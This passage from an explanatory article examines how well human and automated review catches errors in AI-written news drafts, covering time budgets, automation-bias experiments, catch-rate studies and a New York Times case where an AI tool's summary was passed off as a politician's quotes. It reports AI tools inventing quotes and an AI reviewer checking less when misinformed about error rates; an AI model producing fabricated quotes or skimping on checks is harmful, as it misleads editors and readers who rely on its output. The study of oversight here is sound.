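A common precaution is to use models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models and, in one analysis, found an average correlation of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families. That difference would reduce the shared misses in the example only from 4.9 to 4.4. The measured benefit was no larger, with pairs from different families both accepting 8.9% of false claims and pairs from the same family 9.8%. A second method of reading the models' verdicts gave a slight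 difference in the opposite direction. The models judged fixed claims that none of them had written, and the overlap may be greater when one model checks another's text. A checker's accuracy matters more than its developer, but between two equally accurate checkers, a newsroom should still choose the one from a different developer.

Agreement between models has some value. When two of the models in Hobbs and Hinson's system both accepted a claim with high confidence, they were right 98.7% of the time, but such agreement covered only a fifth of the claims.

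### The arithmetic of stacked checks

Suppose a batch of drafts contains 20 errors. A machine that catches 60% of them leaves 8. If a person then catches 70% of those, 2.4 errors get through on average:

20 × (1 − 0.60) × (1 − 0.70) = 2.4

Without the automated check, the same person would let 6 of the 20 errors through, so the check seems to prevent 3.6 published errors. But the 8 errors it missed are probably harder for a person to find than the 12 it caught, just as the errors a reporter misses are harder for an editor to find. This is because a wrong number is easier for both machines and people to find than an unsupported claim about someone's motive.

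Suppose the person would have caught 90% of the 12 errors the machine found and 40% of the 8 it missed. Working alone, the person would catch 14 of the 20 errors (10.8 plus 3.2), the same 70% overall. After the machine has removed the 12 easier errors, however, the person catches only 3.2 of the remaining 8, and 4.8 get through. The machine has prevented 1.2 published errors, a third of the number given by the simple calculation, because the person would have caught most of its 12 anyway.

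The benefit of an automated check can disappear if the reviewer is less careful because a machine has already checked the text. Experiments on automation bias give reason to expect this.

| Checks | Person's catch rate on the errors they receive | Errors published |
|---|---|---|
| Person only | 70% | 6 |
| Machine, then person, all errors equally hard | 70% | 2.4 |
| Machine, then person, harder errors left | 40% | 4.8 |
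| Machine, then a more relaxed person | 25% | 6 |
| Machine, then a person who barely looks | 10% | 7.2 |

At a catch rate of 25%, the newsroom publishes as many errors with the automated check as it would without it. Below 25%, it publishes more errors with the check.

These figures hold only if somebody corrects every error the machine finds. If the machine only issues warnings, a reviewer who has just dismissed 20 false alarms may dismiss a correct warning too. Ignoring 2 of the 12 correct warnings would raise published errors from 4.8 to 6.8, which is more than the newsroom would publish without the machine. A machine with fewer false alarms can therefore be safer even if it catches somewhat fewer errors.

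Newsrooms can become less careful after good results. Press Gazette reported that the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, which has the same owner as VG, found its early ChatGPT summaries so accurate that it almost skipped the human check. Mistakes that the paper could not explain then began to appear. A newsroom can guard against complacency by hiding the automated check's result until the reviewer has compared the draft with the source. This keeps the reviewer from relying on the result, but it gives up the time that the warnings might have saved.

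## Budgeting the time that review takes

A language model saves a newsroom time only if prompting it, checking its output and repairing the mistakes take less time than doing the work by hand. For a single item:

time saved = time by hand − prompting and waiting − checking − (share needing repair × time per repair)

Some errors pass the check, and somebody has to deal with them later, so a full budget also subtracts their cost:

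net saving = time saved − (extra errors that pass per item × cost of one error)

The last term includes only the extra errors, because people also make mistakes when they write without a model. If reviewed drafts contain fewer errors than drafts people write themselves, the term becomes a gain.

### Summaries at *Bergens Tidende*

*Bergens Tidende*, where a reporter and an editor both check every AI summary, is one of the few newsrooms with figures for how long these steps take. Vold, its development editor, told Trattner that a reporter needs three to five minutes to write a summary by hand. Checking the model's version takes the reporter between a few seconds and two minutes, and the editor another minute or two. These times are Vold's estimates, as is the figure of one summary in ten needing a fix, and nobody has timed the work.

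Suppose the paper publishes 18 stories in a day, each step takes the midpoint of its range, and each fix takes two minutes, a figure Vold did not give. Writing 18 summaries by hand would take 72 minutes. Checking the model's summaries would take 45 minutes and fixing them just under four, so the model would save about 23 minutes. The calculation leaves out prompting time because the model starts from a finished story.

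| Assumptions for 18 summaries | By hand | Checking | Fixes | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of every range | 72 | 45 | 4 | 23 |
| Slow writing, fast checks (ten seconds and one minute) | 90 | 21 | 4 | 65 |
| Average writing, slow checks | 72 | 72 | 4 | −4 |
| Fast writing, slow checks | 54 | 72 | 4 | −22 |
| Middle of every range, but the editor would read a handwritten summary anyway | 72 | 18 | 4 | 50 |
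| Fast writing, slow reporter's check, editor would read it anyway | 54 | 36 | 4 | 14 |

The time saved depends heavily on how the newsroom counts the editor's time. If the editor would read a handwritten summary anyway, that reading adds no time and the saving more than doubles. The model then saves time even if the reporter writes quickly and checks slowly. If the editor reads the summary only because a model wrote it, two slow checks take four minutes, as long as writing an average summary by hand. The worst case in the table is unlikely because a complicated story probably slows both the writing and the checking. When every step is at its slowest, the model saves 14 minutes.

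At the midpoints, the reporters save 50 minutes between them, while the editors get up to 27 minutes of extra work. Each reporter saves less than three minutes on a story, which isn't enough time to write another one, but an editor who has to find 27 minutes before a deadline may well drop something else.

This assumes that reporters would otherwise have written the summaries. If the newsroom would have published its stories without them, the model saves no time and adds 49 minutes of checking and fixing a day. The newsroom then has to decide whether 18 summaries are worth that time.

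When one summary in ten needs repair, repairs take less time than checking, but other tools' output may need repair more often. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), two television journalists said they had to edit "about half" of the scripts a tool wrote. If half of the 18 summaries needed a two-minute fix, the saving would fall from 23 minutes to nine. If each fix were a four-minute rewrite, using the model would take nine minutes longer than working without it.

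### What a missed error may cost

A newsroom rarely knows what its next published error will cost. It can, however, work out how expensive an error would have to be to cancel the time saved. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls this the break-even defect cost:

break-even cost of one error = time saved per item / extra errors that pass per item

A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks saves time overall if each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. *Bergens Tidende* saved 23 minutes over 18 summaries, or about 1.3 minutes each. If the model's summaries led to one extra published error per 100, the paper would break even if that error took 130 minutes to deal with. Answering a complaint, checking the story and publishing a correction might take an hour, so on these assumptions the model still saves time. A summary that wrongly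 says a named person was convicted could take lawyers and editors days to deal with, and a count of staff minutes doesn't include the harm to that person.

The number of extra errors is hard to measure. If 2% of the model's summaries contained a published error, compared with 1% of handwritten ones, the paper would have to check about 2,300 of each to detect the difference reliably. That is more than four months of the model's summaries, and reporters would have to write another 2,300 by hand. Most newsrooms will have to guess the number and check whether doubling it changes their decision.

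Measuring only the time spent can make bad review look efficient. Lijo imagines two analysts who each use a model to write a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One compares the draft with company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. The second analyst saves 28 minutes more but leaves the two wrong figures for somebody else to find.

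### How long a check is worth making

Lijo also calculates how long a reviewer should keep looking. Let *q* be the share of drafts with an error, *κ* the average time it takes to find an error that is there, *R* the time to repair it and *c* the cost if it passes. The reviewer searches steadily, so the chance of having missed an error shrinks exponentially with time. The total cost is lowest when:

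checking time = *κ* × ln(*q* / *q*₀), where *q*₀ = *κ* / (*c* − *R*)

If the model's error rate is below *q*₀, checking takes more time than it saves. Suppose 10% of summaries contain an error, finding one takes a minute on average, repairing it takes two minutes and a published error takes up two hours. Then *q*₀ is about 0.85%, and the best checking time is about two and a half minutes per summary. If a published error took up 20 hours instead, the best checking time would be 4.8 minutes, and most reporters at *Bergens Tidende* could write the summary by hand more quickly.

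If the language model's error rate fell from 10% to 1%, the reviewer would need only about ten seconds. But 0.85% of published summaries would still contain an error, because the reviewer would check each one more briefly. In Lijo's model, a better language model therefore speeds up the work but doesn't make the published text more accurate until checking stops being worthwhile. An editor who wants fewer published errors has to make errors easier to find, for example by showing the source passage next to each claim, or tell reviewers to treat a published error as more serious.

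A reviewer who believes that 1% of the summaries are faulty, when 10% are, will save about two and a half minutes on each summary but lose about nine to the extra errors. These results are for an ideal reviewer, and real people don't search so steadily or know the error rate. Lijo tested part of the prediction on an AI reviewer that checked briefs with nine figures each. When told that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, it checked seven fewer figures, and 22.5% of the briefs went through with a wrong figure. None did when it was given the true rate. People may react less strongly to a wrong error rate.

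### Reviewers who did not do the reporting

The saving can disappear when the reviewer has to learn the material first. Suppose the city auditor's report on the bus contract takes 25 minutes to read, and a reporter who has already read it can write the 150-word item in 15. Prompting the model for a draft takes two minutes, comparing the draft with the report takes five, and repairing it takes three, so the same reporter could finish in ten minutes by using the model. An editor who has never seen the report would have to read it first to review the draft properly, which brings the total to 35 minutes, 20 more than the reporter would need to write the item.

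An editor who skips the report can finish in ten minutes, but won't notice the missing sentence about fraud.

Surveys of office workers suggest that cleaning up other people's AI output takes a lot of time. Workday's *Beyond Productivity* draws on a November 2025 survey of 3,200 people who used AI or encountered it in their work at large companies. Respondents estimated how many hours a week AI saved them, and how many they spent clarifying, correcting or rewriting poor AI output from others. The time they spent fixing this output was about 37% of the time AI saved them.

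Trattner contrasts this result with *Bergens Tidende*, where the person who knows the story does the check. The percentages alone don't support the contrast. At the midpoints, checks and fixes take 49 of the 72 minutes that the paper's reporters would have spent writing, or 68%. Without the editor's check, the share is 30%. Workday's 37% leaves out the time people spend checking output from their own prompts, unless they had already subtracted it when they estimated their savings. The company, which sells business software, calculated its totals from the midpoints of the ranges people chose, and nobody observed them at work.

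The other survey, which the coaching company BetterUp ran with Stanford's Social Media Lab in September 2025, concerns "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks substance. *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports that 40% of 1,150 American desk workers had received some in the previous month, and that each case took about two hours to resolve. BetterUp's surveys up to March 2026, which covered nearly 2,300 people in the United States, Canada and Britain, also found an average of roughly two hours.

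Most of those two hours are probably not due to AI. Alex Liebscher, a scientist at BetterUp, told *AB* magazine that workslop took only about 20 minutes longer to deal with than if the sender hadn't used AI. The two-hour average also covers only workslop, and BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* estimates that this is 15.4% of the work people receive. Averaged over everything they receive, the extra time is about three minutes per item. That is still more than an editor at *Bergens Tidende* spends on a summary, but the office documents are longer and the three-minute figure is based on people's memories and guesses.

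Neither survey compared reviewers who knew the material with reviewers who didn't, so they can't show how much of the review time came from unfamiliarity. A newsroom can estimate this more directly by timing an editor as they read the source documents for a few typical items.

### Timed studies

No published study appears to have timed the review of AI drafts in a working newsroom. Trattner asked three Norwegian news organisations what review costs them, and none had measured it. Dungee (2026) reviewed the research for CNTI in *Methods for Evaluating AI Tools in Journalism* and found that little of it deals with how to evaluate such tools. In a note to the paper, CNTI's director, Amy Mitchell, names the effectiveness of human review as a subject for new studies.

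The closest measurements come from other kinds of work. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) timed beginners who wrote audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. Good AI drafts cut their time by more than half, but weaker drafts saved little compared with starting from scratch. Even with good drafts, the beginners could miss subtle inaccuracies, so they may have saved some of that time by leaving errors in. In *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025), professional fact-checkers said that a tool that wrote complete fact-checking articles did not save them much time, because a generated article needed even closer scrutiny than one written by a person.

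Longer tasks offer more room for savings. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals from 44 occupations judge models' attempts at tasks from their own fields. According to Lijo, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to review a model's attempt. Suppose the expert reviews every attempt and redoes the rejected ones from scratch. Then:

time saved = share accepted × time by hand − review time

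The model has to succeed on at least 27% of the tasks (109 of 404) before the expert saves any time. For the summaries at *Bergens Tidende*, which take two and a half minutes to check and four to write, the minimum is 63%. Checking a short text takes a larger share of the time needed to write it, so a model has to be right more often to be worth using.

OpenAI announced that leading models could do the tasks in its GDPval benchmark about 100 times faster than experts. Including the time experts need to review the output and redo inadequate work, GPT-5 would have made them only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast. These last figures were calculated from average times and grades, since nobody timed experts who worked this way. GPT-5 is now an old model, and newer ones would need less redoing. But even a perfect model could not have made the experts four times as fast, because they would still have had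 to review everything.

### Nine minutes a story at Quartz

Dividing a working day by the number of stories one person published gives a rough upper limit on the time they could have spent checking each one. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, found that one person had written at least 52 articles for the business site Quartz on 8 October 2026, probably with heavy use of AI. An eight-hour day would leave at most 9.2 minutes per article for all the work, including finding the story, prompting the model, checking the draft and publishing it.

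Waugh estimates the reporter's output at about 20,000 words a day, or some 385 words per article. At a normal reading speed of 240 words a minute, reading an article once takes more than a minute and a half. Most of the articles are rewrites of other sources. If the source is twice as long as the article, reading both takes nearly five minutes and leaves about four for the rest of the work. A careful person could compare a short rewrite with a single source in that time, but would hardly have time to call anyone or read a company's accounts.

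The reporter may have worked longer than eight hours, and colleagues may have helped with the checking. Still, anyone judging whether a newsroom's review was adequate can start by dividing the working time by the number of items. If a publisher says that one editor checked 200 items in an eight-hour day, each item got less than two and a half minutes on average.

### Does checking everything defeat the purpose?

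Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the Reuters Institute, argues in *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media* that requiring a person to approve every decision undercuts the reason for using AI, which is to work faster or on a larger scale. Simon accepts that different tasks need different amounts of oversight, but thinks the conflict remains.

The figures from *Bergens Tidende* partly support this. If checking a summary takes two and a half minutes and a reporter can write one in four, using even a model that never makes mistakes would be at most 1.6 times as fast. A better model can't raise that limit unless the newsroom also shortens the checks.

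Trattner replies that checking takes little time when the checker did the original work. If only the reporter's one-minute check counts, the limit rises from 1.6 to four times. Every story also has a reporter, so the number of people who know the material grows with the number of stories. This is a good answer for summaries of a newspaper's own articles, and probably for other short texts based on them.

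Relying on reporters who already know the story works less well when the output grows faster than the reporting. If *Bergens Tidende* had a model write ten versions of each summary for different readers, reporters would spend about ten minutes per story on checks, and editors would spend four and a half hours a day. If a model summarized thousands of company reports that nobody in the newsroom had read, no reporter would have a head start. The newsroom would then have to pay for slow review, check a sample and accept that it will publish errors it hasn't seen, or limit how much it has to review, as Scroll does.

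### Time saved as a measure of success

Many newsrooms judge their AI projects by time saved. In the survey by Lambertini and colleagues, 42% of the 390 newsrooms that answered the question named time saved as their main measure of AI success for 2026. Others chose engagement, revenue, volume or lower costs, and 21% had not decided. None of the measures the study lists counts errors. The Cronkite School's *A Field Report*, which catalogued 160 AI projects at 101 news organisations between 2022 and 2025, also found that newsrooms mostly used AI to do their existing work faster.

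Staff cuts could make it more tempting to save time by checking less. Lambertini and colleagues found that 43% of newsrooms expected AI to reduce their headcount within three years, and 39% expected to publish more within one year. A newsroom that cut its staff by 10% and published 20% more would have a quarter less working time for each item. Freja Sofia Kalderén of the Swedish publisher Bonnier suggested in the study that newsrooms could count additional original stories instead of minutes saved. That would show whether the saved time had led to more original work, but neither measure would count errors.

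A newsroom that does measure time should count both the reporter's and the editor's minutes, along with everyone else's, and report the number of errors found after publication beside the total. It should also compare total times instead of averaging percentages. Suppose a model halves the time for a four-minute summary but makes a 100-minute article take 110. The percentages average to a 20% saving, although the newsroom has spent eight minutes more. The method also matters in real data. Lijo found that in an experiment by the research organisation METR, AI slowed software developers down by 19% or by 24% on the same 246 tasks, depending on how one averages.

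## Measuring how many errors reviewers catch

Two studies have counted errors in journalists' AI-assisted or apparently AI-written work, but neither gives the share of errors that reviewers caught, because nobody knows how many the drafts contained before review. In experiments with doctors, teachers and paid volunteers, researchers know the number because they inserted the errors themselves.

### Errors that journalists acted out on camera

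*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* describes a newsroom that researchers ran at a university for 14 weeks. Five journalism students used ReelFramer, a program built on GPT-4, to turn published articles into scripts for short TikTok videos, which they performed. A faculty member acted as their editor. The students made 26 videos, 20 of them with the tool, and the editor published 16.

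An error counted as major if the student had to reshoot the whole video, and as minor if the student had to reshoot only part of it. The editor found 15 major errors and 19 minor ones, and traced 11 of the major errors and 15 of the minor ones to the AI. Two television journalists from local stations then made three videos each over four weeks. Four of their six major errors and five of their eight minor ones came from the AI, and the journalists had not caught them before filming.

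Few of these errors would have required a published correction. The most common major error in the students' videos was a tone so cheerful that the news sounded like an advertisement. The professionals kept pointless dialogue and confusing character names. The researchers had no category for false statements, although some videos had too few facts or left one unclear.

Still, people missed the errors even after speaking the words aloud. One of the professionals performed a line about "training" railings. When the editor asked whether this was a local expression, the journalist said no: "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

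Four of the six major errors that remained came from the AI, but that doesn't tell us what share of the AI's errors the journalists missed. Both journalists edited the scripts heavily before filming, and nobody counted the errors they fixed, so the nine AI errors they left in six videos could be most of the original errors or very few of them. The count also depends on one editor, who talked to the creators and then decided where each error came from.

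Neither professional's third video needed any changes. The editor had already pointed out the problems in their earlier videos, so this feedback may have helped, but two people are too few to tell.

### Why the newspaper audit does not give a catch rate

The newspaper audit by Russell and colleagues found factual errors in 41% of the checked articles that the detector Pangram had labelled AI-generated and in 5% of those it had labelled human-written. Some of these errors would have been easy to find. For example, one newspaper's article about its own history said the paper came out in print five days a week, when it came out twice a week.

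We can't tell from the 41% what share of faulty drafts reviewers let through, because nobody knows which of these articles were reviewed or how many of the drafts were faulty to begin with. If 82 of the 100 AI-generated drafts had contained a hallucination, reviewers would have corrected half of them, but if only 41 had, reviewers would have corrected none.

The labels are uncertain too. Russell and colleagues ran a second detector, GPTZero, on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated, and it classified 108 as human-written. They state that no label proves who wrote an article. Some of them work for Pangram Labs, which makes Pangram, and so have an interest in showing that its labels matter. However, random labelling mistakes would make the two groups look more alike, so such mistakes can't explain the difference between 41% and 5%.

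The way the researchers checked the articles could explain part of the difference. They don't report hiding the labels from the checkers, and someone who expects an AI-generated article to be wrong may search it harder. They also don't report how often two checkers agreed. The newspapers may matter too, because AI-labelled articles were more common at small papers, which may check all their articles less. With 100 articles in each group, chance alone gives a range of about 32 to 51% for the first figure and 2 to 11% for the second.

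### Experiments with known errors

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how well people check single figures against a source. They recruited 2,784 people through an online platform and showed each person ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a statement that the researchers had written but attributed to an AI, such as that a company's emissions in 2020 were 533 tonnes, and participants had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers used the first three tables to influence what participants expected and measured performance on the other seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

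Participants caught 82% of the errors in which the researchers had altered the digits and about 77% of those in which the figure was in the table but belonged to another year or category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors in which the figure broke one of the rules in the instructions, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company. Every screen showed these rules at the bottom.

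A catch rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of errors. Suppose a batch of drafts contains 100 errors, 80 with wrong digits and 20 that break a rule. At these rates, reviewers would catch 72 of them. If 20 had wrong digits and 80 broke a rule, they would catch 41. A newsroom's catch rate could fall when it adopts a model that copies figures more reliably but still misuses them, even if its reviewers are as careful as before.

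Reviewers can also introduce errors. One of the seven tables came with a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. A newsroom that measures how many errors its reviewers catch should also count the correct statements they change.

Biro and colleagues tested 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area on complete drafts, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. They gave the doctors 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained a false statement or a potentially harmful omission. The doctors could edit each reply before "sending" it.

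According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), the doctors sent 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the errors properly. If those ranges describe the four drafts, 25 to 35% of the doctors caught the error in each one. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error. This is about what one would expect, since a doctor with a 30% chance of catching each error would catch all four less than 1% of the time.

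The two sets of figures also suggest that in roughly three out of ten cases, a doctor edited the draft but left the error in. A newsroom that treats an edited draft as proof of a successful review would wrongly count similar cases as successes.

Review has worked far better on medical notes produced by speech recognition. According to *For the record*, a 2026 overview of research on automatic note-taking in healthcare, human review reduced clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that speech recognition often produces a word that makes no sense in its sentence, so a reader can spot it without looking anything up.

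### Wrong advice from a chatbot or a colleague

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 participants, on whether people think for themselves when an AI offers an answer. Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when someone adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. Participants tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

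In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short explanation. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those working alone.

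Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Across all three experiments, they accepted the chatbot's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article on "cognitive surrender".

These acceptance rates overstate the harm the chatbot did, because people working alone also got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway. A better measure is the fall in the share of correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 percentage points. Participants consulted the chatbot on only 53% of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer. If it made no difference to the rest, the share of correct answers would have fallen by about 27 points on the puzzles where they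 did consult it.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether people trust a wrong answer from a human as much as one from an AI, which Shaw and Nave had not done. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers and a mark of 5 out of 10. A list stated which answers were right, so the teachers could easily work out the fair mark. It was 8 for some teachers, who saw four right answers, and 2 for others, who saw only one. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an algorithm had. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

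A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been three points off. When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points off if they believed a colleague had given it and 1.6 if they believed an algorithm had. Adjusting for differences between the teachers raised the estimated effect of the AI label from 0.2 to 0.3 points, which is 22% of the error under the human label. When the 5 was too generous, the teachers were off by 1.8 to 1.9 points, and the label made no reliable difference.

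### What carries over to editors

None of these experiments tested working editors on news drafts. The only professional journalists in this research are the two television journalists who made videos and an unknown number who worked on the articles in the newspaper audit. The experiments also differ from a newsroom in ways that could raise or lower the catch rate.

| Experiment | Items with an error | What people could check against | Main difference from editing news |
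|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | 4 of 7 | The table, on the same screen | Single figures, checked by people without special training |
| Biro and colleagues | 4 of 18 | The patient's message and their own medical knowledge | Nobody received the replies |
| Shaw and Nave | About half of the chatbot's answers | Only their own reasoning | Participants wanted help with a puzzle and had no duty to check anything |
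| Goulas and colleagues | Every mark | A list of right and wrong answers | A number instead of a text |

The experiment with the doctors is the most relevant to drafting, because professionals edited whole texts for which they would normally be responsible. It is also the smallest, with four errors and doctors from a single hospital system. An editor who compares every claim with its source should catch more errors than a doctor who judges a reply by whether it sounds right. But editors have little reason to expect a higher catch rate if they work as those doctors did, since the doctors were experts in their subject too.

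The differences between kinds of error probably carry over to editors better than the percentages do. "Nine of 212 invoices" in the bus item resembles the errors that Beck and colleagues took from another column of the table, because the number 212 appears in the auditor's report. A claim that the company overcharged the city is closer to a broken rule. The reviewer has to know what missing route logs do and don't prove in order to reject it. If editors resemble the participants, they will catch the wrong figure far more often than the wrong conclusion.

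Editors are also unlikely to judge their own catch rate better than doctors do. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the AI drafts safe, according to epocrates, although most had missed errors in them. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment on medical-style classification in which participants who made more mistakes by following an AI's biased advice tended to find that advice more helpful. A newsroom that asks its reviewers whether the process works may therefore get the most favourable answers from those who miss the most errors.

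A researcher on the teacher experiment said in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested." The same is true in newsrooms. They can use the method of these experiments, but they will have to measure their own catch rates.

### Automation bias and the pull of a first answer

The teacher experiment is the clearest evidence of automation bias here, because only the stated source of the mark changed. It also shows that the bias can be small and depend on the situation, since teachers deferred more to an algorithm than to a colleague only when the mark was too harsh. Most of their error was unrelated to AI, as they were still 1.4 points off when they thought a colleague had given the harsh mark.

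Most of the problem seems to be anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It affects text as well as numbers. Harvard AIM's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* describes a study of 100 simulated cancer patients in which the replies that clinicians wrote unaided differed significantly in content from GPT-4's drafts. They also differed from the replies that clinicians wrote with the help of those drafts. An editor who starts from a draft likewise tends to keep its choice of facts, even after correcting every sentence.

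Goulas and colleagues think teachers deferred to the strict algorithm mainly because they saw strictness as a sign of competence. This explanation is uncertain because the researchers asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks, and because the teachers rated the colleague's ability above the algorithm's in both situations.

In two of the experiments, people's performance varied with their attitudes to AI. Participants who liked AI and automation missed more errors in the emissions tables, while sceptics caught more but also rejected more correct figures. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot when it was wrong. Neither experiment assigned these attitudes at random, so something else about the enthusiasts may explain the difference. Even so, a newsroom should avoid leaving review entirely to the staff keenest on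 the tool, who are often the ones who volunteer to try it.

### Fluent wording

A language model's smooth prose removes a warning sign that reviewers rely on with human writers. A reporter who is unsure of a fact may write a vague or clumsy sentence about it, which prompts an editor to ask about it. The contrast between the speech-recognition notes and the doctors' drafts fits this explanation, but the two studies differed in many other ways. None of the experiments tested it directly by giving reviewers the same error in both smooth and awkward wording.

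Fluency may not fully explain why reviewers miss errors. In the video study, awkward phrases were the most common minor error that the students accepted from the AI. When asked why, a typical student said, "I guess it seemed OK." The student journalists were new to making this kind of video and seem to have assumed that the tool knew the genre better. A reviewer who is unfamiliar with a subject may likewise excuse an odd phrase as a technical term.

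### The effort of making a correction

Rejecting a statement usually takes more work than accepting it. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to type in a correction whenever they rejected a figure. These participants accepted more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer of the correct ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

The result matters for the design of review screens. If approving a summary takes one click but rejecting it requires a written explanation, a busy editor has a reason to approve. A newsroom can let reviewers flag a sentence first and explain later, or require a short note for approvals too, such as the source passage that supports the main claim.

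### Rare errors

Reviewers who seldom find errors have less reason to look for them. If a newspaper publishes 20 summaries a day and 1% are faulty, an editor who reads them all would come across about one error a week. Checking less can be sensible, as in Lijo's calculation, if the reviewer knows the true error rate. But a reviewer who misses errors will underestimate how common they are, and may then check even less.

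We can learn little from these experiments about how strong this effect is, because errors were common in all of them. Beck and colleagues tried to change participants' expectations by showing half of them three correct figures at the start and the other half three wrong ones, but both groups did equally well on the tables that followed. Three tables may be too few to make anyone less careful. Participants then saw four errors in seven tables, whereas an editor might approve 300 sound summaries in a row. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of errors in newsrooms where errors are rare than they did in these experiments.

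Warning people that the AI makes mistakes may help a little. In the experiment on biased advice, 93% of participants who were warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the others. But people who noticed some errors may still have missed most of them, and the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong.

Feedback may help reviewers catch more errors. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, half received 20 cents for a correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. PsyPost reports that this half rejected 42% of the chatbot's faulty answers, compared with 20% for the other half. Because the experiment combined money with feedback, their effects can't be separated. But Beck and colleagues offered 75 pence to the most accurate tenth of their participants, without giving them feedback, and the bonus made no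 difference. That suggests the feedback mattered, although the two rewards also worked differently. Editors rarely get such feedback, because missed errors usually stay unnoticed.

### Fatigue and time pressure

Tired reviewers probably miss more errors, but none of the experiments lasted long enough to measure this, so an editor's catch rate at the end of a shift is unknown. The teachers marked one exercise for the main test, and the people checking emissions figures needed about nine minutes for all ten tables. They spent 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the rest, but they may have sped up through practice.

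Shaw and Nave tested the effect of time pressure in their second experiment. A faulty chatbot lowered people's accuracy whether or not they had to hurry. A correct one restored some of the accuracy they lost by hurrying, which helps explain why people under deadline find these tools useful.

Reviewers who take longer don't necessarily catch more errors. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between the time people took and their accuracy, although slower participants did somewhat better after the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other differences. People also spent the same time on wrong figures as on correct ones. A log showing that an editor had a draft open for five minutes can rule out an impossibly short check, but it is weak evidence that the editor found the errors.

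### Reliance on another checker

The students and television journalists in the video study knew that an editor would watch every video and ask for changes, so they may have left some of the judging to her. The study had no comparison group without an editor, so it can't show whether they did.

In the teacher experiment, Goulas and colleagues found that teachers' views of how responsible the grader was for the mark accounted for nearly half of the AI label's effect when the mark was too harsh. They asked about responsibility and competence after the marking, so the order of cause and effect is unclear. If the finding holds, it would also apply to an editor who assumes that the reporter or an automated check has already compared the draft with its source, which is another reason to give each checker a separate job.

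## Tracing published errors to the step that failed

When a newsroom corrects a model's error, it usually gives readers the right fact and sometimes says who or what was to blame. To find which step of the review failed, one also needs to know what the model produced, who had to check it, whether that person had the source, and whether they could have stopped publication. Several recent cases have enough first-hand detail to attempt this. Another lacks that detail, so little can be concluded from it.

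### Quotes that nobody compared with the source

On 14 April 2026 the *New York Times* quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who had left his party "turncoats" who should resign their seats that night. He had not said it. *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (Cyca, 2026) cites a spokesperson for the newspaper, who said that its Canada bureau chief, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech, along with text that looked like quotes transcribed from it but was the tool's own summary of his comments.

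The bureau chief therefore had a link to the source and could have compared the quote with the video. The error changed Poilievre's demand as well as his wording. In the speech that the corrected article quotes, which is from April and not March, he proposed letting voters petition to remove members who switch parties, rather than telling those members to resign at once.

The paper's AI policy requires editors to review any use of generative AI, but it is unclear whether the editors of this article knew about the tool. An editor who reads a quote from a named politician's speech will normally assume that the reporter heard it or read a transcript. If these editors assumed that, reading the article more carefully would not have helped. They would have had to ask where the quote came from.

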